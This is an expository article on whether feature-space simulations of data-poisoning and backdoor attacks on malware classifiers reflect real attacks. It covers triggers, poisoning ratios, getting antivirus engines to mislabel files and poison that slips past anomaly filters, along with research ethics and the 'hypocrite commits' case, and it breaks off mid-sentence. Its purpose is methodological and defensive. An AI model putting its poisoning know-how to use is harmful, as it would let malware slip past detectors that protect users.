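# How well feature-space simulations of poisoning attacks represent real attacks

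## Poisoning attacks, feature vectors and why researchers simulate

A poisoning attack changes a machine-learning model's behaviour by altering its training data. Malware detectors, which classify software as malicious or benign, are a natural target because the companies that build them need enormous numbers of example files and get many of them from services that accept uploads from anyone.

Much of the research on these attacks uses feature-space simulations. The researcher changes some rows in the table of numbers that represents the training files to the model, retrains the model and measures what goes wrong. This involves no malicious upload, and often no malicious file. The simulations harm nobody and cost little, but they skip several steps that a real attacker would have to complete. How useful their results are depends largely on how hard those steps are.

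### How a detector gets its training data

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, describe the usual pipeline for training a malware classifier. Users, who may include attackers, upload files to a threat-intelligence platform. The platform scans each file with several antivirus engines and uses their verdicts to label it malicious or benign. A security company acquires the labelled files and may add a smaller set vetted by its own staff. It converts each file into a list of numbers, trains a model on the lists and labels, and ships the model to customers. Severi and colleagues estimate that good performance takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, so screening incoming files carefully is very laborious.

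For the public dataset *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected and labelled 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 antivirus products. Users had first submitted the files between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers waited before settling the labels, to give the products time to recognise new malware. They labelled a file benign if no product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if at least five products without known business ties to one another flagged it. They discarded files that met neither rule, and any file that closely resembled one they had already picked from the same week.

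These rules would exclude a poisoned file that three engines flag, and might reduce a batch of nearly identical copies from a single week to one. They do not affect rows that a researcher adds to the finished table.

### The feature extractor

A learning algorithm works on numbers, so a feature extractor, which may be an ordinary program or a neural network, first turns each file into numbers. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) represents the extractor as a function φ that maps a file *z* to a fixed-length vector *x* = φ(*z*). The set of real files is the problem space, and the set of vectors is the feature space. A second function, *g*, maps the vector to a score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags the file when the score *g*(φ(*z*)) reaches a threshold.

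Drebin, a much-studied Android malware detector, uses only yes/no features, such as whether an app requests a particular permission or whether its code calls a particular function. It has more than 545,000 of these features, but a toy version with five is enough to show how it works.

| Question about the app | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does it request permission to send text messages? | 1 |
| Does it request permission to read the contacts? | 0 |
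| Does it call the function that reads the phone's identifier? | 0 |
| Does it call the function that switches Wi-Fi on or off? | 0 |
| Does it contain a certain network address? | 1 |

The detector receives only the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). A researcher can simulate a modified app instantly by changing the second entry to get (1, 1, 0, 0, 1). To get the same vector from a real app, somebody has to edit the manifest (the file in which an app declares its permissions), rebuild the app and check that it still installs. Changing a 1 to a 0 can be harder because, as Li and colleagues point out, an app that uses a permission will fail at run time if the manifest no longer declares it. And if a developer changes the fourth entry by copying in a block of code, that block may also read the phone's identifier, which changes the third entry too. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing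 Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such unintended changes side-effect features.

Researchers also can't simply run the extractor backwards, because many different apps share the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) and some vectors match no file at all. For example, the Windows dataset EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024, has one feature that counts a program's sections and another that counts its writable sections. A researcher could write a row with two sections and three writable sections, but no program could produce it. A vector is realizable if some usable file would produce it, and Pierazzi and colleagues give formal conditions for this.

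### What the attacker wants, and who sets the labels

Poisoning attacks have different goals, and a simulation has to measure each differently. An availability attack tries to make the model worse in general, so researchers measure overall accuracy. A targeted attack tries to get one chosen file misclassified, such as a competitor's harmless app, ideally without affecting anything else. A backdoor attack makes the model respond in a chosen way only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the toy app, the trigger might be a 1 in both the second and the fifth place. If enough benign training apps have that combination, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of harmlessness and classify malware with the same two entries as benign. For targeted and backdoor attacks, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs that the model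 misclassifies as intended, and the poisoning ratio, which is the share of training samples that the attacker has poisoned.

Attacks also differ in how the poisoned samples are labelled. In a clean-label attack, every injected sample carries its correct label, and the attacker tampers only with the contents. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with dirty-label attacks, which alter both contents and labels, and label-flip attacks, which alter only labels. All three are easy to simulate because the label is just another column in the table, but in practice the choice between them may determine whether the attack is possible. Severi and colleagues argue that an attacker does not control the antivirus engines and so has little choice but to use clean labels. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) likewise treats control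 of the labelling process as almost impossible.

More recent work disputes this. Lan and colleagues alter benign Android apps so that the engines classify them as malicious. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to get benign Windows programs classified as malicious and malicious ones as benign. In both studies, the attacker causes a sample to be labeled falsely without writing the label directly. A simulation with wrong labels therefore assumes something that a real attacker might achieve against some label sources but not others.

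Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and modifies an input after training so that the existing model misclassifies it. Li and colleagues found that evasion has been studied far more, and much of the theory about feature vectors and real files, including that of Pierazzi and colleagues, is about evasion. The theory also applies to poisoning, but the requirements for a poisoned file are looser. Evasive malware must still work to be of use to the attacker, whereas a poisoned training file only has to get through the feature extractor and keep its label, so Yang and colleagues do not require theirs to run. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned files only have to meet these looser requirements, but the malware that later carries the trigger must work.

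### Two things called "feature space"

Drebin's questions and EMBER's counts are engineered features. A person decided what to record, and the meaning of each number is usually clear. Other models learn their features. MalConv, a detector for Windows programs, takes the raw bytes of a file, and its neural network learns to turn them into intermediate numbers that help it classify the file. Pierazzi and colleagues' definition of a feature mapping covers both cases. This is mathematically reasonable, but it has left the phrase "feature-space attack" with two quite different uses.

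In malware research, "feature-space attack" usually means that someone edited the feature vectors directly, with no file behind them. In image research, it often means that the attacker altered a real image, using a network's internal features as a guide. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to a family of attacks that includes Poison Frogs, a clean-label method from 2018. In Poison Frogs, the attacker slightly changes a picture until the network's internal features for it are close to those of a chosen target picture. The label stays correct, but training on the altered picture makes the network more likely to misclassify the target.

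This works because image networks are differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the learned features and adjust the pixels accordingly. An attacker can't use Drebin's extractor to calculate changes to an app in this way. MalConv fits neither case neatly because a network computes its features, but its input is a program, which may not run after an arbitrary change to its bytes. Strictly, a feature-space simulation is a test in which someone edits vectors or labels directly, whether a person designed the features or a network learned them.

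### Five levels of test

Several designs fall between editing a table and attacking a live company. They differ in how many of the attacker's steps the researchers carry out rather than assume.

| Test | What is real | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-space simulation | The learning algorithm, the clean training vectors and the retrained model | That a usable file with the edited vector exists, receives the intended label and reaches the training set |
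| Problem-space test | The modified files as well, and the vectors that the extractor computes from them | The labels, which the researcher sets, and the victim's collection of the files |
| Local replica | The running of labelling and training systems, on an isolated copy or approximation | That the copy behaves like the original, and that a victim would collect the files |
| Limited live test | The response of a real service to a few marked samples that the researcher can withdraw | That more samples would fare the same, and every step beyond that service |
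| End-to-end attack | Every step, up to the changed behaviour of a deployed model | Only that the result would carry over to other targets |

According to *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, the earliest poisoning attack on a learned malware detector was a pure simulation, in which Sasaki and colleagues let the attacker change both the feature vectors and the labels. Severi and colleagues also began in feature space, but kept the labels correct. They used EMBER's 600,000 labelled training vectors, each with 2,351 entries, and wrote an eight-feature trigger into 6,000 of the benign ones, a poisoning ratio of 1%. With their most effective trigger, a standard decision-tree model detected on average less than 3% of triggered malware, all of which the clean model had caught. This is strong evidence of how the learning algorithm responds to such vectors, but it doesn't show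 that anyone could produce 6,000 programs with those features, which Severi and colleagues treated as a separate question.

For PDF files, the researchers ran a problem-space test, in which they wrote the trigger into actual documents and ran the extractor again to catch side effects. Bugs in the editing tool forced them to limit the trigger to 30 of the 35 features that were supposed to be editable, and to discard the files that came out wrong. These problems don't arise when researchers edit feature vectors directly. For Windows programs, they modified 200 files per model and ran them in a sandbox (an isolated machine for observing programs) to see whether the benign files kept their labels and the malicious ones still did harm. This checks the files but doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

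In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) retrained a classifier on data that included real modified malware files, to which they had assigned false labels. When these files made up 0.5% of the training data, the share of modified malware that evaded the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

Researchers can build local replicas in which antivirus engines label the samples. Yang and colleagues installed 13 antivirus engines, combined their verdicts as a stand-in for VirusTotal and trained eight detectors on the resulting labels. Lan and colleagues set up 14 Android antivirus products on emulated phones and disconnected the server from the internet so that nothing would leak to the vendors. Only nine of the products offered real-time protection without a connection, so isolation can make a replica behave differently from the system it copies.

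Both groups then ran a small test on VirusTotal itself. Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 modified apps, each with a public comment saying it was synthetic, and later had them deleted. Yang and colleagues submitted 60 modified programs. Neither group completed an attack. Yang and colleagues state that their poisoning results hold provided that a victim collects the files. For their targeted attack, Lan and colleagues returned to feature space and generated variants of the TikTok app as vectors. Because a single paper can contain results from three or four levels, it makes more sense to assign a level to each result than to the whole study. The ranking is also loose, since uploading 160 apps is more realistic than a simulation with respect to labels but by itself provides no evidence about training.

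### Why researchers simulate

Lan and colleagues cite safety as their reason for simulating. Other people build datasets from what VirusTotal collects, so repeatedly uploading synthetic malware could contaminate research and products unrelated to the experiment. After showing on a small scale that the engines could be fooled, Lan and colleagues avoided that risk by simulating the rest.

Researchers also simulate attacks because producing real files takes time. Pierazzi and colleagues' system needed a few minutes on average to produce one evasive Android app, which they reasonably regard as alarmingly fast, but poisoning requires many files. At five minutes each, 6,000 files would occupy a single machine for about three weeks, and they would cover only one experimental setting. Severi and colleagues varied the size of the trigger, the number of poisoned samples and the method of choosing features,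 which can be done quickly with vectors. Košťál and Jureček, who did generate tens of thousands of real files, note that repeatedly modifying a program and classifying the result does not scale easily.

Feature vectors also don't change over time. A researcher can split the same data ten different ways and retrain each time, as Lan and colleagues did, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment later. Live engines receive updates that change their verdicts on a given file over time, which is why Joyce and colleagues waited before they fixed their labels. VirusTotal also limits the number of queries, and Yang and colleagues cite that limit as a reason for using local engines.

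Researchers sometimes have to simulate attacks because they can't get the original files. EMBER2024 contains feature vectors, labels and hashes (short fingerprints that identify each file), but not the files themselves, which Joyce and colleagues say they cannot release. They offer code for downloading the files, but it works only for people with the right access to VirusTotal. Researchers without that access can modify only the vectors.

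None of these reasons shows that a simulated attack resembles a real one, and some researchers think the convenience of simulation has drawbacks. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), a paper on hardening detectors, argues that attacks on real files accurately represent the level of threat and that effective defences depend on assessing it realistically. Severi and colleagues partly answer this by presenting their runs with an unrestricted attacker as the worst case for the defender, meant to find out what the model would do if the attacker could set almost any feature at will. The figure of less than 3% is informative as a worst case, but it is not a forecast of what an attacker with real files would achieve.

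## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

The same simulated attack can be excellent evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another, so a poisoning study has to begin by stating what it is meant to show. For instance, the simulation by Severi and colleagues tested a learning algorithm. Showing that a criminal could carry out the same attack on an antivirus company would require further tests.

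### The five steps of an attack

A real attack requires five steps. First, the attacker produces a usable file with the intended features. A label source then gives the file the intended label, and the victim collects it and keeps it through any filtering. Training on the file changes the model in the way the attacker wants. Finally, the attacker exploits the change, for instance by releasing malware that carries the trigger.

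A feature-space simulation tests the training step. It usually also tests part of the exploitation step, because the researcher writes the trigger into the feature vectors of some malware and counts how many the poisoned model misclassifies. It assumes that the building, labelling and collection steps succeed. How much these assumptions matter depends on the claim.

| Claim | What a test of it must cover |
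|---|---|
| "This learner is sensitive to such data" | Training |
| "An attacker can produce such data" | Building, and labelling if the attack depends on the label |
| "An attacker can do this today" | All five steps, under current conditions |
| "This defence works" | Training with the defence in place, on poison that could get through building, labelling and collection and that somebody has designed to get past the defence |

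Security researchers put such assumptions into a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object that most threat models in this field describe only the attacker's relation to the model, which is one part of a larger system. They argue that researchers should assume an attacker can feed arbitrary inputs to a model only if someone could do so in reality, and should account for the components that collect the training data. For poisoning, this means researchers should state what they assume about how poisoned samples are built, labelled and collected.

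They also found that papers use standard terms inconsistently. Some use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model and its training data, while others use it for an attacker who knows the model but not the data. One paper calls the second kind of attacker "gray-box". The difference matters considerably for poisoning because an attacker who can see the clean training data can tailor the poison to it. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box terms and stating, for each component, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero.

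### Counting the samples that reach training

Suppose that a researcher simulates an attack with 1,000 poisoned vectors and measures an attack success rate of 90%. Later tests show that an attacker could build files for 90% of the vectors, that 60% of those files would get the intended label, and that a victim would collect half of the correctly labelled ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The attacker ends up with 900 files, then 540, then 270. The effective number of poisoned samples is therefore 270:

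1,000 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 270

Each percentage has to refer to the files that survived the previous step. If the researcher measured the 60% on a different set of files, such as ones that were easy to build, the product may be wrong.

To find the success rate with 270 poisoned samples, the researcher has to retrain the model with different numbers of them, plot the success rate against the number, and read the curve at 270. Multiplying the 90% success rate by 0.27 as well would predict about 24%, but that assumes each poisoned sample contributes separately. The model learns from all of them together, so the success rate may rise slowly at first and then suddenly, or quickly at first and then level off. Here are two possible curves, also invented.

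| Poisoned samples in training | Success rate, model A | Success rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2% | 40% |
| 270 | 6% | 82% |
| 540 | 55% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

The simulation with 1,000 samples gives the same result for both models. With 270 samples, the attack nearly fails against model A but works almost as well against model B as it does with 1,000, so the prediction of 24% is wrong for both. Multiplication would give the right prediction only if the curve were a straight line through zero.

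Even the value at 270 depends on further assumptions. The amount of clean data has to stay the same. With 99,000 clean samples, the poisoning ratio falls from 1% to about 0.27%. A researcher who shrank the clean data along with the poison would keep the ratio at 1% and measure something else. The 270 surviving samples also may not be typical of the original 1,000. An optimiser tends to push vectors towards extreme values, which may make them both potent and hard to build, so the lost samples could be the ones that contributed most to the attack's effect. Retraining on the vectors of the surviving files is therefore safer than retraining on 270 vectors drawn at random.

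If the victim also collects half of the 360 files that an attacker could build but that got the wrong label, 180 mislabeled files enter training. In a clean-label backdoor attack, these would be harmless files that carry the trigger but that antivirus engines have flagged as malicious. They would teach the model to associate the trigger with malware, so adding poison could even reduce the attack's success. A realistic run would include them, unless the victim discards files with doubtful labels.

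The average number of files collected can also be misleading. Suppose the victim accepts or rejects the whole batch of 540 labelled files with equal probability, perhaps because they all come from one account. The average is still 270, but the victim always collects either 540 files or none. Against model A, the expected success rate is the average of 55% and 1%, or 28%, compared with 6% on the curve at 270. Against model B, it is 45%, compared with 82% on the curve. The researcher therefore needs to know whether samples fail independently or together.

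Losses at the exploitation step are different. They can be multiplied, because the model is already trained and classifies each file separately. If the attacker can add the trigger to only 80% of the malware without breaking it, and model B misses 82% of triggered malware, then about 66% of the malware gets past the model. This assumes that the malware that can carry the trigger is no easier or harder to detect than the rest.

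### Simulation as an upper bound

Researchers who simulate attacks in feature space have a good argument for ignoring most of these losses. An attacker who can use any vector has every option available to one limited to realizable vectors. So if the unrestricted attacker can't do much harm, the restricted one can't either.

To state this precisely, let *X* be the set of all feature vectors and *R* the subset that the real attacker can use. Let *P* be a collection of at most *k* poisoned vectors, and let *J*(*P*) be the attacker's success after the model trains on the clean data together with *P*. Then:

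max { *J*(*P*) : *P* ⊆ *R*, |*P*| ≤ *k* } ≤ max { *J*(*P*) : *P* ⊆ *X*, |*P*| ≤ *k* }

The inequality holds because every collection allowed on the left is also allowed on the right, and adding options can't lower the maximum. This proof doesn't depend on why a vector is missing from *R*, so the inequality still holds if the researcher also excludes vectors whose files would get the wrong label or would never be collected. A single simulation could therefore cover building, labelling and collection without testing any of them.

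However, this holds only if both sides use the same measure of success, budget *k*, labels, clean data, model and training procedure. The researcher must also have found the actual maximum on the right-hand side.

If all this holds, a failed simulated attack is more informative than a successful one. If the best possible collection of 1,000 vectors raises the error rate by only one percentage point, no real attacker with the same goal and budget can do more damage, and the researcher can conclude this without building any files. If the best collection makes the model miss 90% of triggered malware, the real figure could be anything from zero to 90%. Most attack papers report successes, so the inequality supports less of the literature than one might expect.

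### When the bound fails

Researchers hardly ever know that they have found the maximum. Li and colleagues define optimal poisoning as two nested problems: the defender picks the model parameters that minimise error on the contaminated training data, and the attacker picks the poison that maximises the resulting model's error on chosen target files. The poison affects the attacker's score only through the retrained parameters, and it is difficult to calculate how changing the poison changes them. Researchers therefore often simplify the problem, for example by assuming that the model is linear, and the attack they find may be good but has not been shown to be the best.

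Suppose the best attack over all vectors would succeed 90% of the time and the best realizable one 70%, but the researcher's search finds an attack that succeeds only 40% of the time. The inequality holds, since 70 is less than 90, but a researcher who presents 40% as the worst case understates the threat from real files.

Research on evasion shows that weak searches can mislead a whole field. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that seemed strong because the standard attacks, which follow the model's gradients (the calculated effect of each input value on the output), failed against them. The study used purpose-built attacks to circumvent seven of nine defences from one leading conference. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the ad hoc defences of the past decade also seemed strong until better attacks circumvented them, and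 that research on language models may repeat the pattern. Searching for poison is harder than searching for evasion attacks, because testing each candidate in principle requires a new round of training rather than just running the model. There is therefore little reason to expect poisoning searches to come closer to the optimum.

Real attackers may also have options that the simulation leaves out. A simulation with correct labels gives no bound on an attacker who can make the antivirus engines mislabel files, as Lan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues did on a small scale, nor does one limited to 1,000 samples bound an attacker who can easily upload 10,000. In a detector that learns its features, such as MalConv, new training files also change the feature extractor, whereas a simulation on stored vectors holds it fixed.

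Some attackers may corrupt a model without altering its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues cite work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who did this by changing the source code used to train the model. This isn't strictly data poisoning, but it can have the same result. An upper bound on poisoned data therefore does not limit what an attacker can do to the whole system.

### Why defences can reverse the argument

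A defence that stops an unrestricted attacker may not stop a restricted one if the researcher designed the poison before adding the defence. Poison made of feature vectors that no real input could produce may be easier to recognise than real poison.

In the EMBER data, for example, a defender could discard every row that has more writable sections than total sections. This filter would remove many carelessly simulated samples but no real files, poisoned or not.

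Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 poisoned vectors, of which 950 are impossible, and the filter removes those 950. If the earlier curve for model B applies, the success rate falls from 90% to 40%, and the defence looks useful. But an attacker who gets 270 real files into training loses none of them to the filter and still succeeds 82% of the time. The simulation therefore overstates the danger without the defence (90% against 82%) and understates it by about half with the defence (40% against 82%). Real filters are usually less crude than this one, but any filter that looks for unusual vectors could have the same weakness.

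The inequality still holds, provided that *J* measures success with the defence switched on and the researcher searches again for the best poison, rather than reusing poison optimised against an undefended model. An unrestricted attacker who knew about the filter would avoid impossible section counts and might end up with vectors much like those of real files.

Li and colleagues reach a related conclusion from the literature on malware detectors, arguing that effective defences often require the defender to know the attacker's manipulation set, meaning the changes the attacker can make to files. They also report that screening out suspicious examples works against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system, but not against those with full knowledge. This suggests testing a defence at least twice, once on poison restricted to what real files could contain and once on poison optimised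 to get past the defence. Both tests should also record how much clean data the defence discards, because discarding all the data would stop every attack but leave nothing to train on.

### Laboratory results and their limits

Security researchers have long been concerned about the gap between controlled experiments and working systems. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) identified ten common pitfalls and looked for them in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls.

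Two of these pitfalls bear directly on simulated attacks. A lab-only evaluation tests a system solely in the laboratory without discussing its practical limitations. In this study, a threat model is inappropriate if it omits attacks on the learning system itself, such as poisoning and evasion. A condensed version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), reports that lab-only evaluation was fully present in 47% of papers and an inappropriate threat model in 17%. Each pitfall was at least partly present in more than half of the papers.

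The 30 papers mostly use machine learning for security tasks, such as detecting malware or network intrusions. They are not a sample of poisoning studies, so we can't use these figures to estimate how many poisoning studies rely too heavily on simulation. A poisoning study also can't have the threat-model pitfall as Arp and colleagues define it, because its subject is attacks on the learner. But it can make the opposite mistake of assuming an attacker has powers that no real attacker has.

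The definition of the laboratory pitfall is more helpful because it leaves room for simulation. Arp and colleagues regard controlled experiments as legitimate, and counted a pitfall as absent when researchers had narrowed their claims to allow for it. By this standard, a pure simulation study avoids the pitfall if it claims only that a learner is sensitive to certain data. Few papers narrowed their claims this way, though. Across all ten pitfalls, papers discussed only 22% of the instances in their text. Of the 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluations are frequent in security papers.

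The clean data in a simulation can be unrepresentative too. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin, the Android malware detector, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, it caught only 84.6%, although overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the model had partly learned to tell app stores apart. A poisoning curve measured on the first dataset would describe attacks on that model and might not carry over to a detector trained on a better mixture.

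A dataset of network traffic that simulated an outbreak of the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had a similar problem. All the normal traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. A simple rule that counted packets in ten-second windows outperformed an elaborate neural detector when both had to keep false alarms low. The detector's results on this data were real, but they were weak evidence that anyone needed such a complex system.

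*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list of pitfalls before designing an experiment. The guide adds that when the model itself is the target, a meaningful evaluation needs an adversary who adapts to the defence. Testing against such an adversary is also the remedy for the reversal described above.

### Do real attackers behave like simulated ones?

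Apruzzese and colleagues argue more broadly that academic attacks are often far more sophisticated than real ones, and that researchers pay too little attention to cost. They surveyed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on real machine-learning systems, and 27% did not mention cost.

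Their main evidence from practice concerns phishing, in which a fake web page imitates a company's real one. A security firm gave them access to the logs of its detector, which uses image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 inputs as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of these, stopping once they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to confuse the detector. Among them they found blurred logos, cropped images and altered company names, all of which a person could produce by guesswork. This fits the view that attackers prefer methods that take little effort, but the sample contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so an attack that fooled it completely would not appear. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't prove how anyone made a particular page.

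They also describe Facebook's defences against spam. An attacker has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and suspicious patterns of activity before a content classifier matters. This makes even a successfully poisoned classifier harder to exploit, because spam from an account that looks fake might still be blocked.

Their discussion of cost is perhaps the most relevant to feature-space simulations. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common mark, not finding the optimal change to a sample. If the same is true of poisoning, researchers who use feature-space simulations are studying the less expensive part of the attack in detail and assuming that the attacker can do the rest.

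The usual measures of effort, such as query counts and poisoning ratios, can also be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries and the third-placed contestant 608. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the other contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. These figures exaggerate the difference in labour because the winners deliberately waited to see how others did, but they still suggest that a query count is not a reliable measure of effort. In the example above, an attacker who wanted 1,000 samples in training would have to start with about 3,700, and the poisoning ratio would not reflect that extra work.

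All of this evidence is about evasion, and applying it to poisoning without further evidence is risky. Successful poisoning might leave fewer traces than a blurred logo, and companies may already take it more seriously than evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues mention a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which poisoning was the main worry, though most participants did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning.

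Defenders of worst-case research reply that its purpose is to find out whether a system would withstand a determined attacker, not to predict what criminals will do next month. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who know the system fully, where possible, citing Kerckhoffs's principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that a defence has to withstand attacks that do not exist yet. Apruzzese and colleagues largely accept this. They consider it appropriate for research to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, but think it reasonable for companies with limited budgets to deal with common threats first.

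Recent papers argue both sides. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the point about gradients by arguing that an attacker without them could try random changes and keep the best ones, which would be much the same search with less guidance. On this view, researchers use gradients to quickly find weaknesses that a patient attacker might find anyway. This is plausible for evasion if the attacker can test many candidates. It is less convincing for poisoning, because an outsider may wait months for a model to be retrained and then learn very little about which samples had an effect.

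*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the opposing view for network intrusion detection. It repeats the observation that no concrete evidence exists of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection, and argues that most defences against such attacks cost a lot and achieve little. This is a reasonable argument about where to spend money as long as attackers' costs stay the same, but it gives no reason to think that an undefended detector would withstand these attacks if those costs fell.

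## Weighing the harm of live tests and choosing a safer setup

In the worked example above, the amount of poison that reached training depended on how many files got the intended label and how many the victim collected. Laboratory tests can only approximate these two rates. A researcher could measure them by uploading poisoned files to a real service and tracking them, but this would expose people outside the study to some of the harm that a criminal's attack would cause.

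### Who could be harmed

*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) points out that security research can do harm while it is going on, for instance by disrupting services, and after publication, by giving attackers new methods. An upload experiment could cause both kinds of harm.

Users of a detector that learns from the uploaded files have the most to lose. If a company trained its product on enough samples with a backdoor, malware carrying the trigger would get past the product on its customers' machines. A few dozen files are unlikely to have this effect on a training set of tens of millions, but small numbers are not always safe. Lan and colleagues got a chosen harmless app misclassified by poisoning 0.015% of their training data, which would be six files in a set of 40,000 apps.

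Software developers can be harmed even if nobody trains a model on the files. Suppose researchers modify a popular app so that antivirus engines flag it, and a vendor responds with a detection rule that also matches the original. The developer loses installations and may never find out why. Lan and colleagues list such reputational damage among the consequences of a real attack, along with the cost of false alarms to antivirus vendors and the time analysts would waste on apps with no malicious behaviour. An experiment can cause the same problems on a smaller scale.

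Other researchers can be affected much later. Lan and colleagues rebuilt an existing collection of about 41,000 Android apps for their experiments. Its creators could legally publish only the apps' hashes, so Lan and colleagues used these to download the files from VirusTotal. Anyone who assembles a new collection from VirusTotal after an upload experiment could download the experimental files as well, and would have no particular reason to suspect them.

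### Why contamination is hard to reverse

Deleting a file from the service that received it doesn't delete the copies others have already downloaded. The service may know which customers had access to the file, but probably not which of them put it in a training set or passed it on. Some datasets contain only feature vectors, and without hashes, nobody can tell which row came from the deleted file.

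Removing a row from the training data does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The owner has to retrain the model and replace it wherever customers have installed it. A vendor may also have written a detection rule for the file, and that rule will keep working after the file is gone.

Effective poison is also hard to find because its makers designed it to look ordinary. They can publish a list of hashes, but this only helps people who see the list and still have the information needed to use it. A two-week experiment can therefore leave traces in shared data for years, so it calls for more care than a test that slows down a website for a minute.

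### Applying the Menlo Report to an upload experiment

*The Menlo Report* (2012) gave computer security its own statement of research ethics by adapting the Belmont Report, a 1979 guide to ethical research in medicine and the behavioural sciences. It keeps Belmont's three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest.

A hypothetical research group wants to know whether antivirus engines would mislabel modified apps and whether those apps would then enter training datasets. It plans to modify 500 popular free apps, upload them from ordinary accounts without telling anyone, leave them online for a year and look for them in new public datasets.

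Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. The group can't get consent from everyone, since it doesn't know who will download the files. But it can ask the service's operator for consent, and it can avoid involving 500 developers by writing its own apps.

Beneficence means avoiding harm where possible and weighing any remaining harm against the likely benefits. The group should do this separately for each of its two questions. It can observe the engines' verdicts within days, using a few dozen files. To find out about collection, it has to leave the files where strangers can take them. This creates most of the risk, so the collection test needs its own justification.

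Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. The developers of the 500 apps would bear the risk of false alarms, while antivirus companies and the researchers would gain most from the results. The researchers chose popular free apps because they were easy to obtain, which is a poor reason for putting this risk on their developers.

Respect for law and public interest covers copyright in the modified apps, the service's terms of use and laws on computer misuse. It also requires researchers to be open about what they did, so if they plan to upload files in secret, they must at least plan to tell people afterwards.

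With the operator's agreement, a revised experiment might use 40 apps that the group wrote itself and remove them after two weeks. To study collection, the group could run the published selection rules of existing datasets on a local replica. This is much safer, but it answers less of the original question, because the group's apps may not get the same verdicts as popular ones and a company may use selection rules it has never published.

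As the example shows, the principles help researchers find problems but don't determine how much risk is acceptable. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 security researchers about ethics, and those who had read the Menlo Report found it not very "actionable". Researchers also have reasons to judge their own plans generously. In *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, the report's companion, Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013) mention the pressure to publish, get tenure and deliver on grants.

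### The "hypocrite commits" case

The best-known example of a live test that went wrong did not involve machine learning, but its design resembles a poisoning experiment. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, review changes from outside contributors before accepting them. In August 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted intentionally flawed code to see what would happen. They used the term "hypocrite commits" for changes that look like improvements but introduce a vulnerability. They submitted only five of these patches, from two accounts with false identities, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

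The resulting paper is titled *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (TechRadar, *Linux Foundation demands action from university found meddling with kernel*). The researchers made it public in February 2021, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it.

In April, the university sent more patches from a different project, which was meant to find bugs automatically. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, responded by banning the entire university from contributing, as Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* recounts. The ban affected people who had taken no part in the original experiment. On 22 April, the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board stated that the recent patches seemed to have been submitted in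 good faith.

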